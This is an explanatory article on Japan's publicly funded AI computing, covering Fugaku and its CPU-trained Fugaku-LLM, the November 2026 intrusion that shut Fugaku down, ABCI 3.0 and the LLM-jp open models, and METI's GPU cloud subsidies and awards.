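# Fugaku in Japan's AI computing policy, alongside ABCI and METI's subsidies

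## Fugaku and the language model trained on its CPUs

Fugaku is Japan's national supercomputer, housed at the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Kobe. RIKEN, a government-funded research institute, developed it with the electronics company Fujitsu, mainly for scientific simulation. It has only CPUs, the general-purpose processors that also run laptops and web servers. Since 2023, Fugaku has been one of several publicly funded routes Japan has used to try to train its own AI models. The other routes rely on GPUs, which do many simple calculations in parallel and are the usual hardware for AI. These other routes include ABCI, a supercomputer at the national institute AIST; industry-ministry subsidies for companies that rent out GPUs; GENIAC, a programme for model developers; and LLM-jp, a consortium that publishes open models.

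Fugaku's main contribution to this effort so far is Fugaku-LLM, a Japanese language model that a team from universities, companies and RIKEN released in May 2024. RIKEN shut Fugaku down in November 2026 after an intrusion, and it was still off in early December.

### Processors, precision and exaflops

A large language model is a program that predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running text through the model, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting every parameter to reduce it. Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum that does not depend on the other entries, so a processor with thousands of arithmetic units can compute thousands of entries at once.

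GPUs are better suited than CPUs to multiplying matrices. A CPU uses much of its circuitry to get quickly through long sequences of varied instructions, which matters for an operating system but hardly at all for a matrix product. Recent GPUs also contain circuits that multiply small matrices in a single step. Nvidia's GPUs have a further advantage in software because programmers wrote the main training tools for them, and anyone using another kind of chip has to adapt those tools first.

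Precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. Weather simulations usually use 64 bits (FP64), because rounding errors can build up over thousands of steps, each of which starts from the result of the last. Training a language model works with 16 bits (FP16 or BF16) or even 8 (FP8), because each update to the parameters is already a noisy estimate from a small sample of text. With fewer bits per number, a processor can handle more numbers in each operation. The vector unit in Fugaku's processor handles 512 bits at a time, enough for eight FP64 numbers or thirty-two FP16 numbers.

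Engineers measure the speed of the largest machines in exaflops, billions of billions of arithmetic operations per second, or in petaflops, which are a thousand times smaller. These figures mean little without the number format. The American machine El Capitan reaches 1.809 exaflops on the standard FP64 test and 16.7 exaflops, about nine times as many, on a mixed-precision test called HPL-MxP, according to the Russian publisher Открытые системы in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

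The order of Japan's own machines also depends on precision. Fugaku is about three times as fast as ABCI at the arithmetic used for simulation, but slower at the kind that matters for training. In the June 2026 rankings that Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT) summarised in *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), Fugaku came ninth in the world on the FP64 test and ABCI's current version nineteenth. On HPL-MxP, which the ministry describes as a measure of the arithmetic that AI uses, ABCI came eighth and Fugaku tenth.

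### Sovereign AI and the two ministries

Sovereign AI means a country's ability to build and run AI with computers, models and data under its own control. It is a matter of degree. A company can further train an American or Chinese open model on Japanese text, or train a model from scratch on a Japanese computer, and both are called domestic.

In MEXT's policy the idea appears mostly under the heading "AI for Science", the use of AI in research. MEXT's *今後のHPCIの運営や利用制度等の方向性について* (2026) outlines a strategy with three aims, the third of which is to secure international advantage and "strategic autonomy". The ministry lists Fugaku, its planned successor FugakuNEXT and the national network of shared academic computers among the strengths on which the strategy builds. In the supplementary budget presented in *令和７年度補正予算案について* (2025), MEXT asked for 37 billion yen for a programme to transform research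 with AI. The programme's goals include the domestic development of foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses) for science.

Two ministries fund AI computing in Japan. MEXT pays for RIKEN, Fugaku and the National Institute of Informatics (NII), which leads LLM-jp. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) pays for AIST and its ABCI machine, the GPU cloud subsidies and GENIAC, much of it through the agency NEDO. Roughly, MEXT buys computing for researchers and METI buys it for industry. Companies also use Fugaku and academics also use ABCI, but this division explains why Japan has a flagship supercomputer run for scientists and a separate set of AI machines that serve industrial policy.

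### The machine and the rules for its use

Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, each a small computer with a single processor. This count comes from dividing the 7,630,848 processor cores listed in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) by the 48 cores in each processor. Fujitsu and RIKEN developed the processor, the A64FX, for Fugaku using the Arm instruction set, which is common in mobile phones. Fujitsu designed the chip in Japan, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. Each A64FX has 32 gigabytes of very fast memory in the same package, which suits simulation, where processors often sit idle waiting for data.

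The rankings reflect that design. In June 2020, before it had fully opened, Fugaku ranked first on four lists, including the TOP500, which has ranked computers by FP64 speed since 1993. Its TOP500 result is 442 petaflops, or 0.44 exaflops. By June 2026 eight machines were faster. TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten between June and November, so Fugaku is still ninth. It is third on HPCG, a test closer to real simulation programs, which is a strong result for a machine more than six years old. China's LineShine, which leads both lists, also has no GPUs.

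Fugaku's operating cost for fiscal 2026 is about 14 billion yen (some 88 million dollars), including about 13 billion yen for electricity, utilities and other operations. These figures come from a Nikkei Asia report that the Chinese portal 凤凰网 relayed in *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026).

RIKEN opened Fugaku for shared use in March 2021. Fugaku falls under a law on the shared use of large, advanced research facilities, as the news site 日本時事新聞 explained in *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026). Under that law, RIKEN builds and maintains the facility, while a separate foundation, the Research Organization for Information Science and Technology (RIST), selects and supports most of its users. MEXT sets the basic policy for both. Fugaku is also the largest member of HPCI, which connects the supercomputers and storage of Japanese universities and institutes. MEXT commissions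 six bodies to run HPCI, including RIST, RIKEN and NII's parent organisation, according to the ministry's mid-term review, *自己点検結果報告書（中間評価用）* (2026).

The Cabinet Office has set out several ways to get time on Fugaku. Most researchers and companies apply to RIST's open calls, some of them for paid time. A second share of the machine goes to a programme for projects expected to produce early results, and this programme had 20 projects in fiscal 2024. One project that year was in a category for joint work by universities and companies. The government also keeps a share for important or urgent policy needs, which four projects used that year. Fugaku-LLM used this policy route, so its team did not have to compete against climate models and drug screening in an open call. The choice of route shows that the government regarded a Japanese language model as a matter of policy as well as research.

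### Fugaku-LLM, 2023 to 2024

Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech, since merged into the Institute of Science Tokyo), Tohoku University, Fujitsu and RIKEN started the project. Tokyo Tech (2023) announced it on 22 May 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. The project had an allocation on Fugaku from 24 May 2023 to 31 March 2024. The partners said they wanted to improve the conditions for building language models in Japan, publish what they learned, and make Fugaku more valuable to universities and companies. They also wanted training data that others could trace, so that researchers could study bias and false statements in the model's output. Nagoya University and two companies, CyberAgent and Kotoba Technologies, joined in August 2023.

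By the time of the release, the partners gave a more specific reason for training on CPUs. Tokyo Tech wrote in *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) that so many countries were buying GPUs to train language models that there was a global shortage, which made it important to show that CPUs could do the job. The Japanese version of the announcement, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」で学習した大規模言語モデル「Fugaku-LLM」を公開* (2024), adds that the work mattered for economic security because Japan had trained a model on a processor of its own design when it could not easily buy the newest GPUs in bulk. These are reasons to have a fallback. They don't imply that CPUs are better than GPUs for this work, and the team did not claim that they are.

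The first obstacle was that the training software was written for GPUs. Kotoba Technologies ported Megatron-DeepSpeed, a widely used framework for training large models, to Fugaku's Arm processors. Such a port lets the program run, but making it fast also requires rewriting, for the new chip, the underlying routines that multiply matrices and pass data between nodes.

Memory was the next difficulty. The usual training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, counting the parameter itself, its latest correction and a running record of past corrections. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 gigabytes, but a Fugaku node has only 32. The team had to split the model across nodes, and it combined three forms of parallel work. In frameworks of this kind, tensor parallelism splits each large matrix across several nodes. Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers of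 the network to different nodes, which pass their results along. Data parallelism makes many copies of the whole arrangement and feeds each copy different text. After every step, the copies have to pool their corrections through an operation called all-reduce, which adds up numbers from every node and sends the total back to each of them. With thousands of nodes, this communication can take longer than the arithmetic. Tokyo Tech, RIKEN and Fujitsu tuned this communication for Tofu interconnect D, Fugaku's internal network, which links the nodes in a six-dimensional grid with edges that wrap around.

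The team reported making computation six times as fast and communication three times as fast. English-language accounts tend to repeat these numbers without a baseline, but Tokyo Tech's Japanese text gives one for each, and elsewhere calls the baseline "existing technology". The computation baseline is a presentation on batch matrix multiplication for A64FX processors, given at the COOL Chips conference in April 2024. The communication baseline is a talk on faster all-reduce on Fugaku, given at a Japanese computing workshop in March 2024. Both gains therefore compare new software with older software on the same machine, not with a GPU. The partners did not publish the final speed in operations per second or the number of training days with the release. They wrote only that it had become possible to train a large model on Fugaku's CPUs in a realistic time.

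A rough calculation fills some of that gap. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. The team used 13 billion parameters and 380 billion tokens, which gives

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (380 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²² operations.

The training run used 13,824 nodes, just under 9 percent of Fugaku, with a combined theoretical FP64 peak of about 47 petaflops. At that rate, training would take a little over a week. Lower precision raises the peak, but real training reaches only a fraction of any peak, so the run probably took some weeks. That is tolerable for one model of this size. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times the text, would need a hundred times the computation, and the whole of Fugaku has only eleven or twelve times as many nodes as the team used, so the wait would be a serious problem for its developer.

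About 60 percent of the training text was Japanese, and the rest was English, mathematics and program code. The Japanese announcement gives the total as about 400 billion tokens, presumably rounded. CyberAgent, an internet advertising and media company, supplied Japanese data it had collected. Tohoku University gathered training data and chose the model design. Fujitsu carried out the main training and the later fine-tuning. Nagoya University studied how to use the model to generate 3D shapes. The team chose 13 billion parameters because most Japanese companies' models in 2023 had 7 billion or fewer, and because a much larger model would have been hard for others to run.

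The Fugaku-LLM team trained its model from scratch. Most Japanese developers at the time instead took an open model from abroad and continued its training on Japanese text. That is far cheaper and retains what the original model had learned, but nobody in Japan has seen the data used in the earlier training. The Fugaku team could account for the whole training process, which it presented as an advantage for transparency and safety. This is the project's best claim to being sovereign AI in the strict sense.

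Fugaku-LLM scored an average of 5.5 out of ten on the Japanese MT-Bench, in which another language model marks answers to open-ended questions in eight categories. Tokyo Tech called this the best result among open models that developers in Japan had trained on their own data, a comparison that excludes every model built on a foreign one, and so most of the competition. The team also highlighted a score of 9.18 in the humanities and social sciences. If the eight categories count equally, the other seven, which include mathematics, reasoning and coding, averaged about 5.0. The model evidently wrote fluent Japanese but reasoned much less well. These results date from May 2024 and cannot be used to compare Fugaku-LLM with the models of 2026.

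The team published the model on Hugging Face and its code on GitHub on 10 May 2024, under a licence that allows commercial use. Fujitsu began offering the model free through its research portal the same day. The partners expected the lasting benefit to be experience that would inform the design of Fugaku's successor. RIKEN's next step in AI hardware was RIKYU, a GPU machine that entered full service in October 2026.

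### The shutdown of November 2026

An intruder had access to the servers that manage Fugaku between 10 and 13 November 2026. RIKEN and the contractor that maintains these servers noticed suspicious traffic on the 12th and confirmed the intrusion on the afternoon of the 13th. At 4:30 a.m. on the 14th, RIKEN stopped the service and cut off outside access. On the 15th, it cancelled all running and waiting calculations and revoked all users' login keys.

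Users lost computing time, and RIKEN is also treating the names, email and postal addresses, affiliations and telephone numbers of 4,222 Fugaku users as leaked, 日本時事新聞 reported in *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). The names and email addresses of up to 375 RIKYU users may also have leaked. The intruder collected 430 private keys and similar credentials that users had stored on Fugaku to log in to other computers, and tried some of them. RIKEN has asked users to cancel these credentials on the other computers and have new ones issued. Kyoto University switched on multi-factor authentication for its supercomputer on the day the news broke. RIKEN has found no concrete evidence that research results were leaked, though it says the intruder may have reached stored research files.

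On 3 December RIKEN told a MEXT committee that Fugaku was still down, and it has given no date for a restart. GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026) reports that RIKEN will rebuild the affected servers, rearrange the network and add security measures that use AI before it decides when to reopen. RIKEN is also setting up an investigation with outside experts and drafting a reform plan.

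The interruption has left researchers without a flagship machine for three weeks. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) reported that RIKEN chose to put FugakuNEXT on neighbouring land because removing Fugaku first would have left them without one for a long time.

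## ABCI and LLM-jp: public GPUs and open Japanese models

Japan already had a public GPU supercomputer, ABCI (AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure), that could run GPU training software without the porting that Fugaku required. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) built it for AI and has run it in Kashiwa, near Tokyo, since August 2018. The LLM-jp consortium trained its current generation of models on ABCI.

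### From ABCI 1.0 to ABCI 3.0

Each version of ABCI used Nvidia GPUs that were current at the time. The GPU counts and speeds below come from *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024), AIST's own description of the system, and the builders' names come from The Next Platform's *AIST Taps HPE And Nvidia For Next-Gen AI Cloud Machine*.

| Version | Start | Builder | GPUs | Peak at half precision (FP16) |
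|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 2017 | NEC | 400 P100 | 8.6 petaflops |
| ABCI 1.0 | 2018 | Fujitsu | 4,352 V100 | 550 petaflops |
| ABCI 2.0 (added to 1.0) | 2021 | Fujitsu | 960 A100 | 300 petaflops |
| ABCI 3.0 | 2024 | HPE | 6,128 H200 | 6,220 petaflops |

Together, the prototype, ABCI 1.0 and their building cost 172 million dollars. ABCI 3.0 replaced the combined 2018 and 2021 hardware and is about seven times as fast at half precision. AIST opened it in stages from November 2024 and put it into full service on 20 January 2025. METI contributed an initial 36 billion yen (232 million dollars) from an economic-security fund, according to the OECD's *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026). The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) won the contract. Japan owns and runs ABCI, but unlike Fugaku, ABCI depends on a foreign design for its main processors.

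Each of the 766 nodes has eight GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each, about 1.1 terabytes in total, so one node could hold a model the size of Fugaku-LLM during training. Larger models still need many nodes and a fast network between them. Each GPU has its own adapter, which carries 200 gigabits per second over InfiniBand, a fast type of link common in supercomputers. Half the nodes can send data to the other half at full speed, which helps when copies of a model combine their updates during training. All nodes share 75 petabytes of flash storage for training data and saved models.

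ABCI's TOP500 result of 145 petaflops understates the full machine's performance. TOP500 lists a theoretical peak of 181 petaflops for the system as tested, but Takano and colleagues give 415 for all of ABCI 3.0, so AIST evidently tested only part of it. This partly explains Fugaku's threefold lead at FP64.

Electricity is one limit on how much computing ABCI's users get. The building can supply 6 megawatts. Each H200 can draw 700 watts, so the GPUs alone could use 4.3 megawatts. ABCI's operators sometimes cap the nodes' power to keep the system stable. NII's director, Sadao Kurohashi, told a MEXT working group in April 2026 that NII had measured one ABCI node running at two-thirds of its normal speed because of a power cap.

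### Who gets time on ABCI

Organisations pay for ABCI in advance by buying points in lots of 1,000, and the system deducts points as their programs run. Under ABCI's fee rules for 2024, unused points normally expire at the end of the fiscal year in March. A point cost 220 yen in 2024. For ABCI 3.0, AIST lists a standard price of 3,300 yen per node per hour, or 4,950 yen for a node reserved in advance.

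ABCI's *Development Acceleration Use* describes a scheme under which many research projects pay about half as much. The projects must concern advanced AI, which includes work on training data, evaluation and the education of specialists. Users must be universities, public bodies or non-profits in Japan, or pay with public research money. They must also let ABCI publish a summary of the project and a yearly report on its results.

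In fiscal 2024, smaller Japanese companies could get the discount without a publicly funded project. The fiscal 2025 rules removed that option, which fits poorly with AIST's stated aim of encouraging AI startups.

For the largest projects, ABCI introduced a further scheme in fiscal 2026. ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026) offers 15 percent off the discounted rate to projects that reserve at least 32 nodes, or 256 GPUs, for 90 days or more. They pay 229.5 points per node per day instead of 270. If a point still costs 220 yen, the smallest eligible project comes to

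32 × 90 × 229.5 × 220 ≈ 145 million yen.

A funded national project can afford that, but it is well beyond an ordinary laboratory's budget. The scheme does not compensate developers if power caps slow their reserved nodes.

Demand has exceeded the machine's capacity in both of its full fiscal years. ABCI restricted the issue of points from 21 August 2025 because use had exceeded its forecasts, and in October it closed applications for the rest of the year (ABCI, 2025). When service for fiscal 2026 began on 30 April, ABCI at first took applications only from continuing users and limited how many extra points they could request (ABCI, 2026). It then announced the end of point issuance for fiscal 2026 on 30 October, according to the headlines in ABCI (2026), which mention no new hardware. RIKEN shut down Fugaku two weeks later, so its AI users could not simply buy time on ABCI instead.

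ABCI has served about 3,000 users since 2018, and more than 60 projects had discounted access by May 2025. Some of these projects continue training foreign models, while others train models from scratch. The Swallow project, run by the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, mostly takes the first approach. Swallow LLM's *Open Japanese LLMs from academic research and development* reports 135 models and 2.3 million downloads by February 2026. One of the project's recent models, GPT-OSS Swallow, is an open OpenAI model with additional training, including on Japanese text, according to AIST's report on its use of ABCI.

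The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) started from scratch. NICT's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築* reports a Japanese model with 208 billion parameters, sixteen times as many as Fugaku-LLM. NICT prepared 12 terabytes of Japanese text for it. NICT also developed models of 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters with the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, which had built its earlier PLaMo models on ABCI.

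### The computers LLM-jp has used

NII started LLM-jp in May 2023, the same month Tokyo Tech announced the Fugaku project. LLM-jp began as a study group for researchers in language processing and computer systems, and by March 2026 it had more than 2,600 participants from universities, companies and institutes. They build models together and publish the training data and software along with the trained parameters, so other researchers can study how a model came to behave as it does.

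The consortium's first machine was mdx, a platform that nine universities and two research institutes run jointly. It lets a project set up its own virtual computers on shared hardware. From July 2023 LLM-jp used 12 mdx nodes with a total of 96 A100 GPUs to train LLM-jp-13B on about 300 billion tokens, nearly half Japanese and nearly half English. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a RIKEN AI centre and a network of university computing centres paid for the time, according to NII's *Development of the Large Language Model "LLM-jp-13B" with 13 Billion Parameters* (2023). The model was the same size as Fugaku-LLM and came out almost seven months earlier. NII rated it as comparable with existing Japanese models.

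In October 2023 LLM-jp began building a model with 175 billion parameters on ABCI, after winning a place in an AIST programme for large language models. A model of that size needs more than thirteen times the computation of LLM-jp-13B for the same amount of text. The large model that NII eventually released has about 172 billion parameters. NII trained it on commercial cloud GPUs, first Google's with support from GENIAC and then SAKURA Internet's with a MEXT subsidy. NII published a preview in September 2024 and presented it as the world's largest model with open training data. But LLM-jp's *Models / Corpus / Tools* states that users need approval to download the base model and may not redistribute it or use it for certain purposes.

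LLM-jp was using ABCI again by January 2025, when ABCI 3.0 went fully into service. NII's report on that first quarter describes experiments with mixture-of-experts models, which hold many specialised blocks of parameters but use only a few of them for each token. They therefore need less computation to run than ordinary ("dense") models of the same total size.

These moves depended on where capacity and funding were available. Takano and colleagues acknowledge that the older ABCI could not meet the demand for generative AI in time, and LLM-jp's computing time came from separate programmes with their own budgets. Moving was fairly easy because mdx, ABCI and the clouds all had Nvidia GPUs. Fugaku would have required different software.

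NII's releases for LLM-jp-13B and LLM-jp-4 do not list Fugaku among the computers used, and there is no sign that the consortium trained a model on it. However, Rio Yokota of Tokyo Tech, one of the leaders of Fugaku-LLM, also worked on parallel computing methods for LLM-jp.

### LLM-jp-4 and LLM-jp-4.1

In April 2026 the National Institute of Informatics (NII) released the first LLM-jp-4 models, which it had trained from scratch on ABCI 3.0. Its *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"* describes a dense model with 8.6 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. Training used about 11.7 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training the smaller model took about 6 × 10²³ operations, twenty times as many as Fugaku-LLM, because it was trained on thirty times as much text, though it has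 fewer parameters.

Most of that text is English. The corpus that NII assembled for the main stage of training has 19.5 trillion tokens, of which 17.8 trillion are English and 700 billion, under 4 percent, are Japanese. NII adjusted how often training drew on each part, so the share of Japanese the models actually trained on may have been higher. Still, the figures show how scarce Japanese text is at this scale, and Fugaku-LLM's training set had only about a third as much of it.

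On the Japanese MT-Bench, the 8.6-billion-parameter model scored 7.54 and the mixture-of-experts model 7.82. OpenAI's GPT-4o, already two years old, scored 7.29, and Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 7.14. GPT-5.4, which graded the answers, scored about 8.9. It is a stricter judge than the model LLM-jp had used before, so these scores are not comparable with Fugaku-LLM's 5.5. In a summary for MEXT, Kurohashi made the more modest claim that LLM-jp had reached the level of Qwen3.

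The National Institute of Informatics (NII) published the newest release, LLM-jp-4.1, on 28 September 2026. NII improved the last stage of training, in which a model learns from example answers and from comparisons between better and worse ones. The three models have 8.6, 32 and 33.2 billion parameters, and their Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. According to NII's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026), they can now call outside programs, a basic requirement for AI agents.

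*国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that NII used up to 16 nodes with eight H200 GPUs each, and that training the largest model on example answers took about 67 hours. In a broad set of tests, that model beat Qwen3-32B and roughly matched OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b. It trailed newer open models of similar size, including Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, especially in mathematics and science.

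Its Japanese MT-Bench score fell from 8.00 to 7.76 because NII had trained the models to answer only what the user asked, and longer answers tend to score higher on the test. NII now treats MT-Bench as a secondary measure.

NII also accepted lower scores because of licensing concerns. Its internal experiments showed that training data published for other models would greatly raise results on AIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, but NII left the data out. The consortium does rely on foreign models elsewhere. It used gpt-oss-120b to grade answers for LLM-jp-4.1's preference training, and the LLM-jp-4 models follow the architectures of Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. NII plans a model with 332 billion parameters for fiscal 2026, but LLM-jp's list of releases does not yet include it.

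### Safety and transparency research

MEXT funds this work through a project at NII on the transparency and reliability of generative AI. LLM-jp has a working group on safety and publishes AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset for testing how models handle risky requests. On that test LLM-jp-4.1's largest model scored 4.08, up from 3.79 for its predecessor and slightly above GPT-4o's 4.00, while GPT-5.4 reached 4.43. LLM-jp warns in its notes on the predecessor that it had not tuned those models to keep their output safe and in line with what people intend.

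NII also publishes its failures. LLM-jp-4.1 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT because it was trained partly on other models' output. NII filtered such statements out of the training data, and correct answers about the model's identity rose from 8 out of 24 to 23. But correct answers about other companies' AI fell from 17 out of 18 to 9, and the model more often made up answers about things that do not exist. A narrower filter fixed these problems, but the model then identified itself correctly only 16 times out of 24. NII released the version trained with the broader filter and described the problems. Users of a closed model would have had little chance of learning the cause of such an error.

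Other NII researchers used ABCI to test factual accuracy, check individual steps in mathematical reasoning and study how models store information, according to NII's report on its reliability research. Public computing time also helped outsiders in a competition to improve LLM-jp models at school mathematics. The three best teams had all received computing time through NII, according to its competition report, and the winner scored 92.3 percent.

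Running open models for the whole academic community would take far more hardware than these projects do. The University of Tokyo now offers LLM-jp-4.1 to researchers in a free trial on mdx's GPUs. Kurohashi estimated for MEXT that a full service used daily by some 1.4 million researchers and students would need about 200 nodes with eight H200s each, then doubled that to 400 to keep response times reasonable. That is more than half the size of ABCI 3.0. NII put the cost at about 10.5 billion yen a year for publicly owned machines and 14 billion for commercial clouds, and has begun discussing the cheaper option with mdx.

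## METI's money for GPU clouds, GENIAC and Noetra

ABCI accounts for only part of METI's spending on AI computing. Since 2023 the ministry has also paid part of the cost of GPUs that private companies buy to rent out. In 2024 it added GENIAC, which pays for model developers' computing time. In June 2026 it chose a new company, Noetra, for a subsidy that could reach about eight times the cloud awards listed below.

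### How an economic-security law pays for GPUs

The cloud subsidies come under the Economic Security Promotion Act, a 2022 law intended to protect Japan's supply of essential products. The government designates "specified critical products" by cabinet order, including batteries, semiconductors, aircraft parts, permanent magnets and "cloud programs", the software that lets customers use a provider's computers over the internet.

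METI gave its reasons in a January 2023 policy, revised in February 2024. Companies with their main operations in Japan held about 30 percent of the domestic market for basic cloud services, and their share was falling. Three American companies and one Chinese company held about 70 percent of the world market. Large cloud providers have lower costs per user, so METI expected the gap to widen until the Japanese companies left the market. Government offices, power companies and banks would then have to keep important data on services that Japan does not control.

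The designated product is software, but METI can still subsidize GPUs because it treats AI foundation models as a kind of cloud program and the computers that train them as production equipment, like the machinery in a battery plant.

A company that wants a subsidy first consults METI and then submits a plan for ensuring supply. METI checks the plan and can consult outside experts. For the 2024 round, METI's *AI基盤モデルの開発環境整備に係る事前調査について* (2023) said an independent committee would conduct a review before the ministry decided the amounts. After approval, the company applies separately to NEDO, which manages the fund, reviews the application and awards the grant. METI's *Q&A（クラウドプログラム）* (2024) adds that companies must report every year and need advance permission to delay a service or reduce its capacity. If METI withdraws its approval, NEDO can ask for the money back.

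The call of February 2024 set these main conditions:

- The company must offer at least 0.75 exaflops by September 2025, or 7.5 exaflops by March 2028, counted at half precision.
- It must plan for at least 100 users and manage the service mainly from Japan.
- Its prices must be below the market rate, to help startups.
- It must keep the service going for at least three years after installing the machines.

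METI also favoured plans that offered as much capacity as possible to developers outside the applicant's corporate group. It did not require Japanese chips, and companies with foreign partners could apply.

METI offered up to half of eligible costs to companies with 2,000 employees or fewer, and up to a third to larger ones. It capped eligible costs at 7.7 billion yen per exaflops. The cap makes it possible to work out how much computing a company must provide to receive its full award. SAKURA Internet, a cloud company based in Osaka, won up to 50.1 billion yen in April 2024. Even at the higher rate, that requires

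50.1 ÷ (7.7 × ½) ≈ 13 exaflops,

about twice the capacity of ABCI 3.0. The real figure may turn out lower, because METI let applicants count chips that did not exist yet. A chip due for announcement in 2027, for example, counted as three times as fast as a current one.

### The awards

The sums below are maximums. The 2023 figures come from Global Trade Alert's *Japan* (2023) and a separate Global Trade Alert entry on SoftBank. The April 2024 figures come from METI's *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024). METI's *Press Conference by Minister Saito (Excerpt)* (2024) confirms SoftBank's second award. METI's announcement doesn't give each company's rate, so the rates here combine the rules of the 2024 call with a Nikkei report relayed by The Asia Business Daily.

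| Approved | Company | Maximum subsidy (billion yen) | Share of eligible costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2023 | SAKURA Internet | 6.8 | – |
| 7 July 2023 | SoftBank | 5.3 | – |
| 15 April 2024 | SAKURA Internet | 50.1 | a third to a half |
| 15 April 2024 | GMO Internet Group | 1.93 | a third to a half |
| 19 April 2024 | KDDI | 10.24 | up to a third |
| 19 April 2024 | Highreso and Highreso Kagawa | 7.70 | a third to a half |
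| 19 April 2024 | RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | 2.56 | a third to a half |
| 10 May 2024 | SoftBank | 42.1 | up to a third |

These awards add up to about 127 billion yen, three and a half times METI's initial contribution to ABCI 3.0. SAKURA and SoftBank account for more than four-fifths of the total. METI also approved cloud plans from the University of Tokyo and the drug-discovery company Xeureka in 2023, and another from SAKURA in February 2024.

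METI wanted Japan to have 60 exaflops of computing for generative AI by March 2028. METI minister Ken Saito said in May 2024 that SoftBank's award should be enough to reach that goal. The target is for installed machines, so Japan could meet it even if many of the GPUs were unused.

Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, classes SAKURA's first grant as "certainly harmful", its label for measures that discriminate against foreign businesses. METI's case for the scheme also relies on a preference for local suppliers. If the largest providers keep winning because they are already large, a Japanese company cannot catch up without help, and the ministry regards the loss of a domestic supplier as a security risk. This argument supports helping a company become competitive, but it would be harder to apply to one that still needed subsidies after several generations of GPUs.

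### What the companies built

SoftBank, one of Japan's largest mobile operators, started its AI computing platform in September 2023 with about 2,000 Nvidia GPUs and 0.7 exaflops. By the end of October 2024 it had added about 4,000 newer GPUs and reached 4.7 exaflops, according to SoftBank (2024). That gave it nearly as many GPUs as ABCI 3.0. SoftBank was aiming for 25.7 exaflops and expected to spend about 150 billion yen on the expansion, so METI's second award would cover about 28 percent. According to a Jiji news agency report carried by Arab News Japan, the subsidy would help SoftBank buy Nvidia chips, and startups would be able to use the machine.

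For its first years, however, SoftBank's platform mainly served the company's own model development rather than startups. SoftBank gave initial use of it to its subsidiary SB Intuitions, which develops Japanese language models. SB Intuitions' *Further Capital Spending and Expansion of AI Computing Platforms by SoftBank Corp* (2024) set out a plan to use the platform for a model with 390 billion parameters by March 2025. SoftBank announced a GPU cloud for outside customers only in May 2026, with a launch planned for October, as w.media's *SoftBank to launch AI data center GPU cloud in Japan* (2026) reports. The announcement came more than two years after an award that METI had justified by the needs of "a wide variety of AI developers". The rules allow this delay because they call for outside access as far as possible and set no date for it.

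SAKURA rents out most of what it buys, so its results are a better guide to demand. In the year to March 2026, the company cut its forecast sharply, said publicly that it had spare GPUs and made a loss. By August 2026, all its GPUs were in use. The article *〈1年で需給一変の深層〉"GPU余剰で赤字転落"から一転･･･｢さくらインターネット急回復｣が映す国産クラウドの現在地* (茶山, 2026), in the business magazine Toyo Keizai, describes the recovery.

ABCI was turning users away in the same fiscal year that SAKURA had spare GPUs, so Japan evidently did not have a simple shortage of GPUs. The most likely explanation is price. ABCI charges many researchers half its standard rate, while SAKURA has to recover its costs even with a subsidy. A laboratory that could not get time on ABCI may not have been able to afford SAKURA. Large customers also rent hundreds of GPUs for months at a time, so the end of one contract can leave a provider of SAKURA's size with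 many idle GPUs.

On 28 July 2026 SAKURA's board approved a further investment of about 26 billion yen in servers with Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs and related equipment, according to 东方财富网's *樱花互联网拟投资260亿日元建设生成式AI基础设施 引入英伟达新一代GPU设备* (2026). The company expected to borrow most of the money and to receive the equipment in January 2027, but had not decided when to put it into service. SAKURA will still have to repay the loans if demand falls again as it did in 2025. Telecompaper's *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries partners Sakura Internet on sovereign AI infrastructure* reports that the company has also agreed to explore modular data centres with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which makes power and cooling systems.

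Sharing machines is one way to cope with uneven demand. SAKURA, the telecoms company KDDI and the GPU cloud company Highreso have agreed to use each other's GPUs and refer customers to each other, according to Data Center Dynamics. They also planned a shared system at KDDI's data centre in Sakai, near Osaka, on the site of a former LCD factory. KDDI planned to install Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that work closely together, and to open the site in fiscal 2025. All three companies receive METI money, so the agreement should help the ministry get more use from the machines it subsidised. It also reduces price competition between them, at least for the customers they refer.

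### The government as a customer

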